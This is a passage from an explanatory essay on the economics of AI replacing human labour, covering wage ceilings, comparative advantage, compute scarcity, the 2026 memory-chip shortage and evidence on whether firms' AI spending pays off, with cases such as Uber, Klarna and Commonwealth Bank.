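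One of Drum's readers objected that every cashier job she had ever had also included cleaning the floor and stocking the shelves. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will replace ordinary cashiers soon, but a shop with a remote cashier has already given that work to someone else. It has also installed a screen and camera, connected the till to the internet and written instructions for somebody who has never been in the building. An AI cashier needs all of these, so the shop has already paid much of the last-mile cost of automating the cashier's task.

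The same is true of call centres, which have recorded calls, written scripts and kept customer records on computers for decades. Low pay therefore protects offshore workers from automation less than it protects equally low-paid workers on site.

The Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes call centres, still reports growth. This would be expected if AI replaced the most expensive agents first, but also if companies were simply moving calls from rich countries to the Philippines, as they have for many years.

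### How long does a low wage delay a machine?

Low wages have affected which employers buy a machine first and how long others wait, but the wait can be short. In Allen's original calculation, the French spinner would have earned a 15% return if the jenny had cost 100 livres instead of 140, a cut of 29%. Even on the slowest of the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of getting a fixed, modest level of ability from AI has been falling by about 40% a year. If running costs were the only obstacle, a gap like the French one would close in less than a year.

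The delay can also be very long. Allen mentions that in the 1950s, nearly two centuries after Hargreaves, many Indian women still spun part-time at home on traditional wheels, and the government was promoting a hand-operated machine with four spindles to replace the wheels. India already had modern cotton mills with much better machines, but the wheels survived in homes where women had few other ways to earn money.

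Low wages in one country don't stop inventors in another from improving a machine. Allen estimates that the jenny cost at most £500 to develop, and argues that nobody in France or India had a reason to spend even that. British inventors did, and Samuel Crompton later combined the jenny with another machine to make the spinning mule. By 1850 the mule was profitable in many places, and manufacturers there did not have to pay for the decades of work behind it. AI developers similarly build their models mainly for customers in rich countries, then sell the same models everywhere.

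Robots will take longer to reach low-wage countries, because each one costs money to build. Agility's Digit costs about $13 an hour on the company's busiest schedule, far more than a hotel cleaner in Manila earns. A call-centre agent in the same city probably earns more than the cleaner, and is much easier to replace.

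## If computing power is scarce, who does the low-value work?

A hotel cleaner in Manila keeps her job because a robot would cost more than her wages. If AI could do every job, computing power might become expensive because everyone would want it. Some economists think people could therefore keep much of the world's low-value work, even if machines would do it better.

Their argument rests on comparative advantage, the idea that people should do the work for which they give up the least. The economist Daniel Susskind explains it with the footballer Lionel Messi. Suppose Messi were also the fastest knitter in the world. He would still be foolish to knit for a living, because every hour of knitting would cost him an hour of a footballer's pay. That lost pay is his opportunity cost. Slower knitters could earn almost nothing at football, so they give up very little by knitting.

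Much the same is true of a chip in a data centre. If it earns its owner $40 an hour writing software, an hour spent on work worth $5 instead loses the owner $35. Even if the AI did that work well enough to make it worth $10, the owner would still lose $30. So people keep doing the $5 work as long as there are too few chips to write all the software customers want.

Prices bring this about without anyone planning it. Software companies bid up the rent of a chip to nearly $40 an hour, which raises the running cost c in the break-even rule. A person is then cheaper for the firm with the $5 task.

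### Which work would the chips do first?

The $40 and $5 example assumes that both jobs take the same amount of chip time. If one chip-hour could replace ten hours of the $5 work, it would earn $50, more than it earns writing software. Chip owners care about the value of the work per chip-hour, and a low wage is a poor guide to that. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Work | Cost of a person per hour | Chip-hours to replace that hour | Value per chip-hour |
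|---|---|---|---|
| Answering simple emails | $5 | 0.1 | $50 |
| Writing software | $120 | 3 | $40 |
| Legal research | $80 | 4 | $20 |
| Cleaning hotel rooms | $17 | 50 | $0.34 |

The worst-paid work in the table goes to AI first. If the chips ran out partway through the legal research, the rent on them would settle at about $20 an hour. Lawyers would do the rest, and cleaners would keep all of their work, because replacing an hour of cleaning with AI would cost $1,000.

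A shortage of computing power protects low-paid work that would take a lot of computing to automate. Refund requests and other short office tasks are also low-paid, but they take very little computing to automate, so a shortage would not do much to protect the people who handle them.

### Work that growth depends on

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens to this division of labour in the long run. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that developers have found a way to do every kind of work with computing power, and that the amount of computing power keeps growing without limit. For each kind of work,

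**X = L + Q/α**

where

- X is the amount of the work that gets done;
- L is the number of hours people spend on it;
- Q is the computing power that goes into it;
- α is the computing power it takes to replace one hour of a person's work.

α can be enormous, as long as it is finite. For example, a machine therapist might need a huge amount of computing power to make up for not being human. Restrepo doubts that patients would insist on a person if the machine were always available, knew them perfectly and never got tired. For physical work, Q also includes the energy that machines use.

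Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Growth depends on bottleneck work, so if the amount of it stays the same while the economy grows, its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, delivering goods and doing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level without holding back growth. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts, design, customer support and possibly academic economics as examples.

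In the long run, machines do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose every new house takes 100 hours of design and 1,000 hours of building, and that AI does all the design while people do all the building. Doubling the number of chips then doubles the number of designs but adds no houses. An extra hour of building becomes more valuable and an extra design less valuable, until new chips are worth more in building than in design.

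This is consistent with the Messi example, in which everyone specialises, because the theory of trade allows a large country to make both goods while a small one specialises. In Restrepo's model, the machines eventually resemble a very large country. People can go on building houses beside them, but they cannot charge more than it would cost to have the machines do the same work.

Supplementary work may stay entirely human because computing power has more valuable uses. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to replace, but Restrepo's paper only calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. If all work turns out to be a bottleneck, machines end up doing some of every kind of work.

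### The wage ceiling

Once machines can do a job, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than the machine would cost. If an hour of someone's work takes ten chip-hours at $2 each, that person can earn up to $20 an hour. If it takes one chip-hour, the limit is $2. The ceiling also moves with the price of chips:

| Chip-hours to replace an hour of work | Ceiling at $0.20 a chip-hour | Ceiling at $2 | Ceiling at $40 |
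|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2 | $20 | $400 |
| 1 | $0.20 | $2 | $40 |
| 0.1 | $0.02 | $0.20 | $4 |

People can earn less than the ceiling, and in Restrepo's model, people whose work nobody automates always do. So many people are available for that work that it pays too little to justify using chips.

A worker's wage ceiling depends on which task she can do that would take the most computing power to automate. A clerk who can also clean hotel rooms has a cleaner's wage ceiling, at least until many other clerks switch to cleaning too.

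The ceiling does not rise as the economy grows, so workers' share of income shrinks. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. At 10¹⁶ operations per brain, the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers have 35,000 times as much computing power as its computers. If the computers' total capacity grew a millionfold, workers would receive at most 3.4% of all income, and the owners of computing power would receive nearly all of the rest. These figures depend on the brain comparison, which is very uncertain, but a different brain figure would only change how long the fall takes.

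Workers' share can fall this far without anyone taking a pay cut. Whether individual workers suffer during the transition depends on what limits automation. If chips are the constraint, firms automate gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least computing, and workers have time to move. If chips are plentiful and software is the constraint, firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it, and wages for that work can drop suddenly.

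### Work that needs a body

Computers do mathematics easily but struggle to pick up a cup, which a toddler can do. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Bara (2025) uses it in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* to argue that people could keep doing physical work for a long time.

Bara assumes that replacing an hour of desk work takes 10¹⁴ operations and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹, or ten million times as many. The chip from the earlier brain calculation performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and costs $2 an hour. It would do the hour of desk work in a tenth of a second, for far less than a cent. The hour of physical work would take it 278 hours and cost about $560, which is too expensive to justify replacing a cleaner.

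The two figures are probably too far apart. GPT-5's computing cost 76 cents a task in *GDPval*, which is cheap but far above Bara's figure for desk work. The figure for physical work looks too high, at least for simple jobs, because one version of Google DeepMind's robot model runs on the robot itself rather than on hundreds of data-centre chips.

In Bara's worked example, computing power grows by 22% a year. Machines can do all the desk work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. Workers' share of income falls from 100% to 50% at the first date and to zero at the second.

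These dates are unreliable because Bara starts the example with 10²² operations a year, but elsewhere in the note says the world's AI chips can perform 10²² every second. That rate is about 31.5 million times higher. With the higher figure, machines could do the desk work at once and the physical work within about six years.

The example also covers only about 500,000 workers. For 3.5 billion workers and the higher starting figure, the physical work would take about 50 years, or about 14 if computing power doubled every year. Physical work comes last in every version, but the wait ranges from a few years to most of a century.

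In Restrepo's model, α can differ from task to task, so a large gap between desk work and physical work fits it without any changes. Bara therefore misdescribes the model as assuming that all work is equally hard to automate. Bara does add the case where machines can never do some essential physical task. Workers would then permanently keep a fixed share of income, which is half in the example. Their pay would have no ceiling, because no machine could compete with them, and it would grow by about 10% a year along with the economy.

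### When thinking is cheap and doing is not

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, reach a related conclusion without assuming that any task is impossible. They divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which they must do in person. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. Intelligence work may still be a very large share of the economy, since about 60% of workers could work remotely at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic.

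Most products need both. A restaurant needs a recipe and a cook, and a better recipe does not help once the cook has no time left. A simple formula with this property is

**Y = 2 / (1/I + 1/P)**

where Y is output, I is intelligence work and P is physical work. If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the intelligence work raises output to 1.33, and multiplying it by 100 raises output to 1.98. No amount of intelligence can raise output above 2 while physical work stays the same. (Kording and Marinescu use a more general formula and choose its settings from data on manufacturing.)

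As AI takes over the intelligence work, people move into physical jobs. Economic growth increases demand for physical work, which pushes pay up, but competition for those jobs also increases, which pushes pay down. In the main simulation, wages rise at first and then fall as office workers run out of other jobs to move to.

Faster growth in AI can prevent the fall in wages. When Kording and Marinescu let the stock of AI double every six months, wages rose throughout automation and then levelled off. The extra output made up for the crowding.

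The effects on wages and the wider economy depend largely on how easily virtual products can replace physical ones. If pupils learned as well from an AI tutor at home as in a classroom, demand for classroom teachers would fall just as former office workers applied for teaching jobs. Wages would then drop more steeply as automation neared completion, although the economy as a whole would gain more.

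The model is not very reassuring for people who already clean rooms or cook, because the work stays human but many better-educated people seek it. Kording and Marinescu recommend more investment in buildings, tools and equipment, which would make each physical worker more productive. They also assume that robots will improve much more slowly than software. That assumption was safe until recently, but looks less safe after the progress of Google DeepMind's robot models in 2026.

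### Can chips stay scarce?

Chips are manufactured goods, and when manufactured goods are expensive, companies build more factories. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes this point in a January 2025 blog post, *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*.

Byrnes begins with two principles that economists accept. The first is that there is no fixed stock of jobs, so when the population grows, people find new things to do and labour keeps its value. The second is that when demand for a product grows, manufacturers make more of it and it usually ends up cheaper. A human-level AI is both a worker and a product, since it consists of chips, software, electricity and robots. Its price should stay high by the first principle and fall by the second.

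If the price is high, anyone who can build more AI will make a fortune doing it. If the price is low, the AIs will find profitable new uses for AI. Byrnes concludes that the price at any moment depends on whether supply or demand is growing faster, and that the two could keep driving each other up, producing economic growth of far more than 100% a year. Most economists would call that absurd, so Byrnes describes the problem as a trilemma, in which at least one of three respectable beliefs must be given up.

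People who rely on comparative advantage expect demand for computing power to outpace supply, while Byrnes expects supply to keep up. Based on how much computing the brain does, Byrnes guesses that human-level AI would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also started from the brain and got $200,000 an hour. These estimates differ by a factor of two million, so they are not much use, but the point about factories doesn't depend on either.

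One of Byrnes's readers objected that AI labour is not a single market. Programming needs only chips, for example, while nursing would also need robots, so AI could be cheap in one field and scarce in another for many years. That seems right, and it is the best reason to expect people to keep doing physical work for longer.

In *Discussion*, a formal comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give reasons to doubt that computing power will keep growing quickly. Restrepo assumes that it grows, so the model leaves out chip factories and power stations. Thompson and colleagues note that the yearly improvement in what a dollar buys in ordinary processors fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. They also warn that materials such as rare earths could become a limit that more AI labour cannot remove.

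AI chips have not yet slowed in this way, and their performance per dollar is still rising quickly. Developers can also get more out of the chips they have by improving their algorithms. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms for language models had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power, while more efficient hardware had the effect of a 45-fold increase. Better algorithms need no factory, and they lower the wage ceiling directly. If they cut the ten chip-hours in the first example to one, the worker's wage ceiling drops from $20 to $2 at the same chip price.

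### The memory shortage of 2026

The current shortage of memory chips is a good test of how quickly factories respond. AI processors need large amounts of very fast memory, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) reports that demand for it has left other industries short too.

Computing power did become more expensive. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, rose 22% in a month to $3.28 an hour in early September. Old chips normally get cheaper, but companies that could not get enough of the newest ones were renting H100s instead. By mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 an hour, although the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026).

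Memory makers expect the shortage to last. Samsung forecast in July that it would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and continue through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Micron has already committed most of next year's supply (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, said in an interview that supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). New capacity arrives slowly because manufacturing has become so complex (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

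These companies gain from such forecasts, because worried customers sign long contracts. Samsung is moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding agreements that last several years. Others expect the shortage to end sooner. The consultancy Sigmaintell predicts that the gap will narrow significantly in 2027 and that the market may shrink in 2029 (Chiang, 2026). Some investors even worry about a glut, which could come as early as 2028 according to the headline of Wang (2026), *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*.

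The forecasts disagree by a year or two, which matters to a company buying memory but not to the question of whether people will still do low-value work in 2040. Byrnes compares AI to socks. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, they would be expensive until manufacturers built more factories, and then the price would come back down. Memory factories take years to build, while a sock factory might take months, but companies are building them.

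The shortage has also been too mild to protect many workers. If the price of a $0.50 refund attempt rose by 22%, the firm paying $24 an hour would pay about $1.76 per accepted piece instead of $1.63, and would still save more than $4 on each. Only the firm paying $3 an hour would choose human workers over AI, because it would go from breaking even to losing 14 cents a piece.

For the software tasks in METR's records, computing cost about 3% of what a human would charge. Chip rents would have to rise about 33-fold, to roughly $90 an hour, before computing alone cost as much as the engineer. If AI could do everything, demand might push rents that high, but manufacturers would then have an enormous incentive to build more chips.

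### Does the remaining work pay a living?

Comparative advantage explains why there is something useful for people to do, but not what they will earn. Slow knitters have work because Messi plays football instead of knitting, but if a machine can knit a jumper for 50 cents, they have to knit jumpers for less than that.

Matthew Barnett makes this argument in an essay for Epoch AI, starting from a standard formula for the output of an economy:

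**Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ**

where

- Y is output;
- A is the level of technology;
- L is labour, including AIs that can do any job a person can;
- K is physical capital, such as factories, roads and railways;
- a and b are numbers between 0 and 1, which show how strongly output responds to labour and capital.

In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ. Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as L grows, unless better technology or more capital offsets the fall. The table assumes a starting wage of $30 an hour, a = 0.6, and no improvement in technology. In the last column, b = 0.3, and land, which cannot grow, accounts for the remaining 0.1.

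| Labour force, including AIs, grows | Capital stays fixed | Capital grows equally, no land limit | Capital grows equally, land is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $11.94 | $30 | $23.83 |
| 100-fold | $4.75 | $30 | $18.93 |
| 1,000-fold | $1.89 | $30 | $15.04 |

Barnett thinks AIs could multiply much faster than physical capital. The world's stock of computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railway network would take a huge amount of planning and many permits. Technology would improve at the same time, so Barnett thinks wages could well rise for many years after human-level AI arrives. But technology cannot improve forever, and land and energy would eventually become the limit.

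AI would also remove the normal lower limit on wages. In an economy of humans, pay cannot stay below the cost of food for long, because people die and labour becomes scarce. AIs need only energy, and might use less of it than a person does for the same work. Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

The formula treats each AI as an extra worker who competes with people equally in every task. If AI were a thousand times better than people at programming and only slightly better at cleaning, adding more AI would affect cleaners' wages more like extra equipment than like extra cleaners. Wages for physical work would hold up better than the table suggests, until there were enough capable robots.

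Restrepo is more optimistic, concluding that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a region without AI and produce what they used to produce there. This argument holds only if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. People in the AI-free region would also need land, and if data centres and solar farms could pay more for it than farmers could, workers might not be able to afford to move. Restrepo calculates that wages and rents combined would still rise in that case, but the gain would go to landowners.

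Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computers. Thompson and colleagues point out that work today is already partly automated, and that going from there to full automation might not make workers better off. For example, a job's pay has tended to fall when machines take over its most expert parts.

Byrnes doubts that much work will be left for people in any case. He argues that a company run by a superhuman AI would not hire most adults, just as it would not hire a moody seven-year-old, because it could make another copy of the AI for less. Susskind thinks people would keep some work, either because customers prefer a human, as chess fans prefer to watch human players, or because people think it is wrong to let a machine make decisions such as criminal sentences.

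A low wage might still buy a lot if goods became cheap enough. Another of Byrnes's readers expected AI to reduce the price of manufactured goods even faster than it reduced wages. If prices fell to a tenth of their current level, $2 an hour would buy as much as $20 does now. The reader made an exception for housing, because regulation keeps it expensive, and if Barnett is right about land, food might not get cheaper either.

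People could also live on income other than wages. Barnett mentions investments, welfare payments and charity, and Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the income from it. In the earlier example, where workers receive 3.4% of all income, a 3.5% tax on the rest would raise enough to double their income.

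## Do firms that use AI in place of staff earn their money back?

Companies have been paying for generative AI since 2023, so there is now some evidence of the returns. News reports often conflate three claims, any one of which can be true without the others: that firms spend more on AI than on the people who use it, that the spending brings no measurable gain, and that replacing staff with AI saves money.

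### Bills larger than the payroll

Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning at the chip maker Nvidia, saying his team's computing bill was "far beyond the costs of the employees". The article also reports that Uber's chief technology officer had already used up the company's 2026 AI budget.

Neither example shows that AI costs more than the workers it replaces. Catanzaro's team does research on AI models, which takes a lot of computing however many people work there. Uber's AI spending exceeded its budget, not its payroll. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that Uber must have set that budget in 2025, before anybody knew how popular coding agents would become.

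Even a real comparison with payroll would give little information about profit. For example, a team that costs $2 million a year might produce work worth $5 million.

| What the company does | Staff | AI | Value of the work | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses no AI | $2m | $0 | $5m | $3m |
| Gives the team AI, and its output rises a lot | $2m | $3m | $9m | $4m |
| Gives the team AI, and its output rises less | $2m | $3m | $7m | $2m |
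| Replaces half the team with AI | $1m | $0.4m | $5m | $3.6m |

In the two middle rows, the AI bill exceeds the payroll and nobody has lost a job. The company gains $1 million in one and loses $1 million in the other. It replaces people only in the last row, where the AI bill is smallest.

### Leaderboards and spending caps

Uber spent its budget for AI coding tools in four months after ranking its teams by how much they used the tools (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). Andrew Macdonald, the chief operating officer, said it was very hard to connect the extra use with, say, 25% more useful features for customers. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that the company now limits each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool.

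Willison calculates that two tools used up to that limit would cost $36,000 a year per engineer, about 11% of the $330,000 that the median Uber software engineer in the United States earns. The tools would therefore pay for themselves if they made the engineer about 11% more productive. That is less than half of Macdonald's 25%, and it would be hard to detect by counting features, because features take different amounts of work. Macdonald's remark means only that Uber doesn't know whether the tools pay for themselves.

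Other companies also rewarded staff for using AI. *Employers cut back on AI as costs soar* (Dobson, 2026) reports that Meta's internal leaderboard recorded 85,000 employees using more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days before the company shut it down. That is about 700 million tokens each. *Our AI agent experience* (Cohen and Mohen, 2026) estimates that an office worker who asks a chatbot 30 questions a day uses about 1.3 million tokens a month, which costs roughly $6.

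David Kryscynski, a professor at Rutgers University, told Dobson that this was like giving every employee a credit card and rewarding whoever ran up the largest bill. Employees rewarded for using tokens will use them on things that aren't worth the money, so bills from this period are a poor guide to what AI has to cost.

*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping AI use and Amazon had dropped its own leaderboard. One Microsoft division cancelled its Claude Code licences but moved its engineers to a coding tool from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In October, the consulting firm Accenture began paying centrally for only $29 of Claude use per person per month and charging the rest to individual projects, though it denies that this is a firm limit. Accenture had earlier found that fewer than 10% of users and workflows accounted for most of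 the bill in nearly every case it examined.

Very high spending is also rare among companies. The heaviest users spend around $7,500 per employee a month, according to figures from the payments company Ramp in Landymore (2026), *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*. That is about $357 per working day, which is as much as the median small firm expected to spend per employee in the whole of 2026, according to a survey of 734 finance chiefs in Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. For firms with 500 or more staff, the median was $258 for the year.

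### The 95% failure rate

The most quoted evidence that AI spending brings no gain comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which the NANDA project at the MIT Media Lab published in summer 2025. The report claims that 95% of companies get nothing from AI spending. Investors sold technology shares after reading the headlines, and Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) argues that they misread the report as a judgment on AI as a whole.

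The NANDA researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, held 52 interviews and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences, according to Virtualization Review's *MIT report finds most AI business investments fail, reveals GenAI divide* (2025). This is a reasonable way to learn what managers find difficult but a weak basis for a percentage, because people at four conferences are not a random sample of companies, and public announcements rarely include what a project earned.

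Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) traces the study's 95% figure to a chart about task-specific AI tools. Of the organisations in the chart, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into regular use. So about a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95% had never run one. The chart also shows 40% of organisations regularly using general-purpose models such as ChatGPT.

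A firm may also gain from AI without seeing it in its accounts. At the average US labour cost of $46.89 an hour, a full-time employee costs about $97,500 a year, and $258 of AI is about a quarter of one percent of that. Even if the firm got back twice what it spent, the gain would be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in sales and pay.

### What executives report

Larger surveys find small gains. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about how AI had affected their own firms over the previous three years. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of the executives reported no effect on sales per employee, and more than 90% reported no effect on the number of staff. Productivity rose by an average of 0.29% over that period.

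Those averages are approximate, because the executives chose between broad bands and the researchers gave each band a single value (2.5% for any gain below 5%, for example). The sample is unusually good, however, because central banks helped recruit most of the respondents and the executives' past forecasts of their own sales and hiring have been close to what happened. For the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. A group of British firms that expected cuts said about two thirds of them would come from hiring fewer people.

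Baslandze and colleagues measured AI's effect on productivity in two ways and got different answers. Finance chiefs estimated that AI raised output per worker by about 2% in 2025, but the figure calculated from their answers about revenue and staff numbers was 0.6%. The researchers suggest that the revenue arrives later, noting that the direct estimates for 2025 match the revenue-based forecasts for 2026. Executives may also overrate a tool they chose to buy. Results for 2026 are needed to tell which explanation is right.

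In the same survey, firms that invested in AI mainly to develop products or reach customers had productivity growth about 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 than firms that didn't rate those reasons highly. Firms that invested to reduce labour costs showed no reliable difference in productivity growth. Replacing staff may still be profitable, since a firm can save on wages while its sales stay flat. But the results suggest that most of the early gains came from selling more rather than employing fewer people.

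### What company and payroll records show

Official records avoid the problem of executives judging their own results. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official data on their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, such as customer support, accounting and software development.

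Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours for chatbot users and similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Two years later, the difference was close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also did not cut staff or wage bills relative to others. Young workers were doing worse in occupations exposed to AI, but not because of the firms that had adopted chatbots.

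This is strong evidence that early chatbots did not replace many workers in Denmark. It is of little use for judging profit, because the company accounts available to the researchers ended in 2022. The evidence also stops in December 2024, before capable agents were common.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in data on about 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024. Successful firms are more likely to adopt AI, so a simple comparison would credit AI with success that came earlier. The researchers therefore matched each European firm with similar American firms and used their adoption rate to predict the European firm's. They estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment. The gains were concentrated in medium and large firms, and were bigger where firms also spent on software, data or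 training.

The 4% is hard to compare with the 0.29% that executives reported. Aldasoro and colleagues count big data analytics and older kinds of machine learning as AI, so much of the gain they found may not come from chatbots. Their method also assumes that American adoption is related to a European firm's productivity only through AI. If technology was improving in the same industries in America and Europe for other reasons, the estimate is too high.

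The best evidence on profit comes from very large companies. For *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the annual reports of 510 companies from 2016 to 2025 and score each company's use of AI from 1 to 5. In 2025, 11% had AI deeply built into their business and another 10% used it in production. Profit margins followed a J-curve, falling at first as adoption increased and then rising above their starting level. The study found no link between AI use and revenue per employee.

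The researchers stress that they are describing a pattern, not a cause. The scoring method may also partly produce the pattern, because a company could score 5 only if AI was already a core part of its "strategy and financial performance". A chip maker making large profits from the AI boom would get that score without having replaced any staff.

A study of US Census data listed in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) also found a J-curve, with older establishments losing money or output in the short run before gaining in the long run. A firm that reorganises its work has to pay for training and integration before it benefits, so even a good investment in AI can be unprofitable in its first year, as a bad one can. An unprofitable first year is therefore weak evidence that AI will never pay.

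### Two companies that replaced staff

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month, two thirds of its service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, cut the time to resolve a query from 11 minutes to under two, and would add $40 million to profit that year.

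At 160 hours a month, 700 agents would have spent about three minutes on each of those chats. Either the assistant was doing mostly quick work, or the agents had been talking to several customers at once. The $40 million comes to about $57,000 per agent, or $27 an hour, which is much more than an offshore agent costs. Klarna was either replacing fairly expensive agents or counting other benefits as well.

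In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Many commentators took this as proof that the replacement had failed, but in November 2025 the company said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna has not published what the poorer service cost it in lost customers, so its real return could be lower than these savings suggest.

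In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in customer service after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said calls were increasing. In August the bank apologised and withdrew all the cuts.

The bank's own figure was weak support for cutting 45 jobs. If a call takes 15 minutes, 2,000 calls take 500 hours, or about a week's work for 13 people. The calls would have had to average about 50 minutes to fill a week for 45 people.

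Small firms sometimes report larger savings. Cohen describes a company that was quoted $60,000 for a website and instead had three of its own staff build one with AI in three days. Their nine days of work cost about $3,400 at the average US rate, and the tokens cost a few hundred dollars. Cohen also says the company hired one well-paid marketer instead of several at $60,000 each. Cohen and Mohen both run companies with an interest in AI, and managers whose websites went wrong are less likely to write about them.

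### Automation that is only slightly better

A firm can earn its money back by replacing staff and still do little good for anyone else. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation" in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). The machine is just cheap enough to replace the worker, but not cheap enough to make the economy noticeably richer.

In their account, automation affects workers in two opposite ways. It takes tasks away from them, which lowers the demand for labour. It also makes production cheaper, so customers have more money to spend and employers need more people for the remaining tasks. The size of this benefit depends on how much cheaper the machine is. In the simplest version of their model,

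**change in total pay = a × ln(H/M) + ln(1 − a/s)**

where

- a is the share of all tasks that firms automate, measured by value;
- H is what a person costs for those tasks;
- M is what the machine costs;
- s is the share of income that goes to workers.

The table shows the effect of automating 1% of tasks when workers receive 60% of income.

| Machine's cost, compared with a person | Gain in output | Loss from fewer tasks | Change in total pay |
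|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05% | −1.68% | −1.63% |
| 50% | 0.69% | −1.68% | −0.99% |
| 25% | 1.39% | −1.68% | −0.29% |
| 10% | 2.30% | −1.68% | +0.62% |

Workers as a group gain only if the machine costs less than about 19% of what a person costs. This calculation assumes that the total stock of machines is fixed. Over a longer period, firms would invest more, which would raise pay. People would also find new kinds of work, which Acemoglu and Restrepo consider the main reason past automation did not ruin workers.

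The firm's decision depends only on its own saving. If a job costs $30,000 a year and a machine does it for 5% less, the firm saves $1,500 a year. If set-up costs $1,000, the firm recovers its money in eight months. The economy gains at most the same $1,500, while the worker may spend months looking for another job and then earn $5,000 less.

Taxes can widen the gap between what the firm gains and what society gains. Suppose a worker receives $20 an hour, payroll taxes bring the firm's cost to $25, and a machine does the same work for $23. The firm saves $2 an hour by switching, but it uses $23 worth of chips, electricity and engineering to replace work that a person was willing to do for $20.

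Low-paid work is especially likely to be automated in this way. In the refund example, an accepted result from the AI costs 27% as much as one from the $24-an-hour worker, 38% as much as one from the $12-an-hour worker and the same as one from the $3-an-hour worker. The gain from switching therefore shrinks as the wage falls. British executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected a similar pattern. Shops and wholesalers forecast the largest job losses from AI, at 2% over three years, followed by hotels and restaurants at 1.8%, but hotels and restaurants were also among the firms expecting the smallest productivity gains.

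The saving grows if AI keeps getting cheaper. The slowest rate that Gundlach and colleagues found was 1.7 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a machine that starts at the same price as a person would cost less than 19% as much as the person after a little over three years. Review and set-up costs would probably fall more slowly.

### Work that nobody was paid to do

AI often does work that nobody would otherwise have done, but all these comparisons assume that a person would have done it. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. This work included small fixes, nice-to-have dashboards, and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. Anthropic's staff are enthusiasts with easy access to the company's own product, so the share is probably lower elsewhere.

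In Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Danish workers, about 17% of chatbot users had also taken on new tasks because of AI where their employer promoted its use, compared with about 8% where the employer did not. Some of those tasks, such as checking the AI's output and writing rules for its use, come with using AI and don't add to output. 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job, which helps explain why wage bills did not fall.

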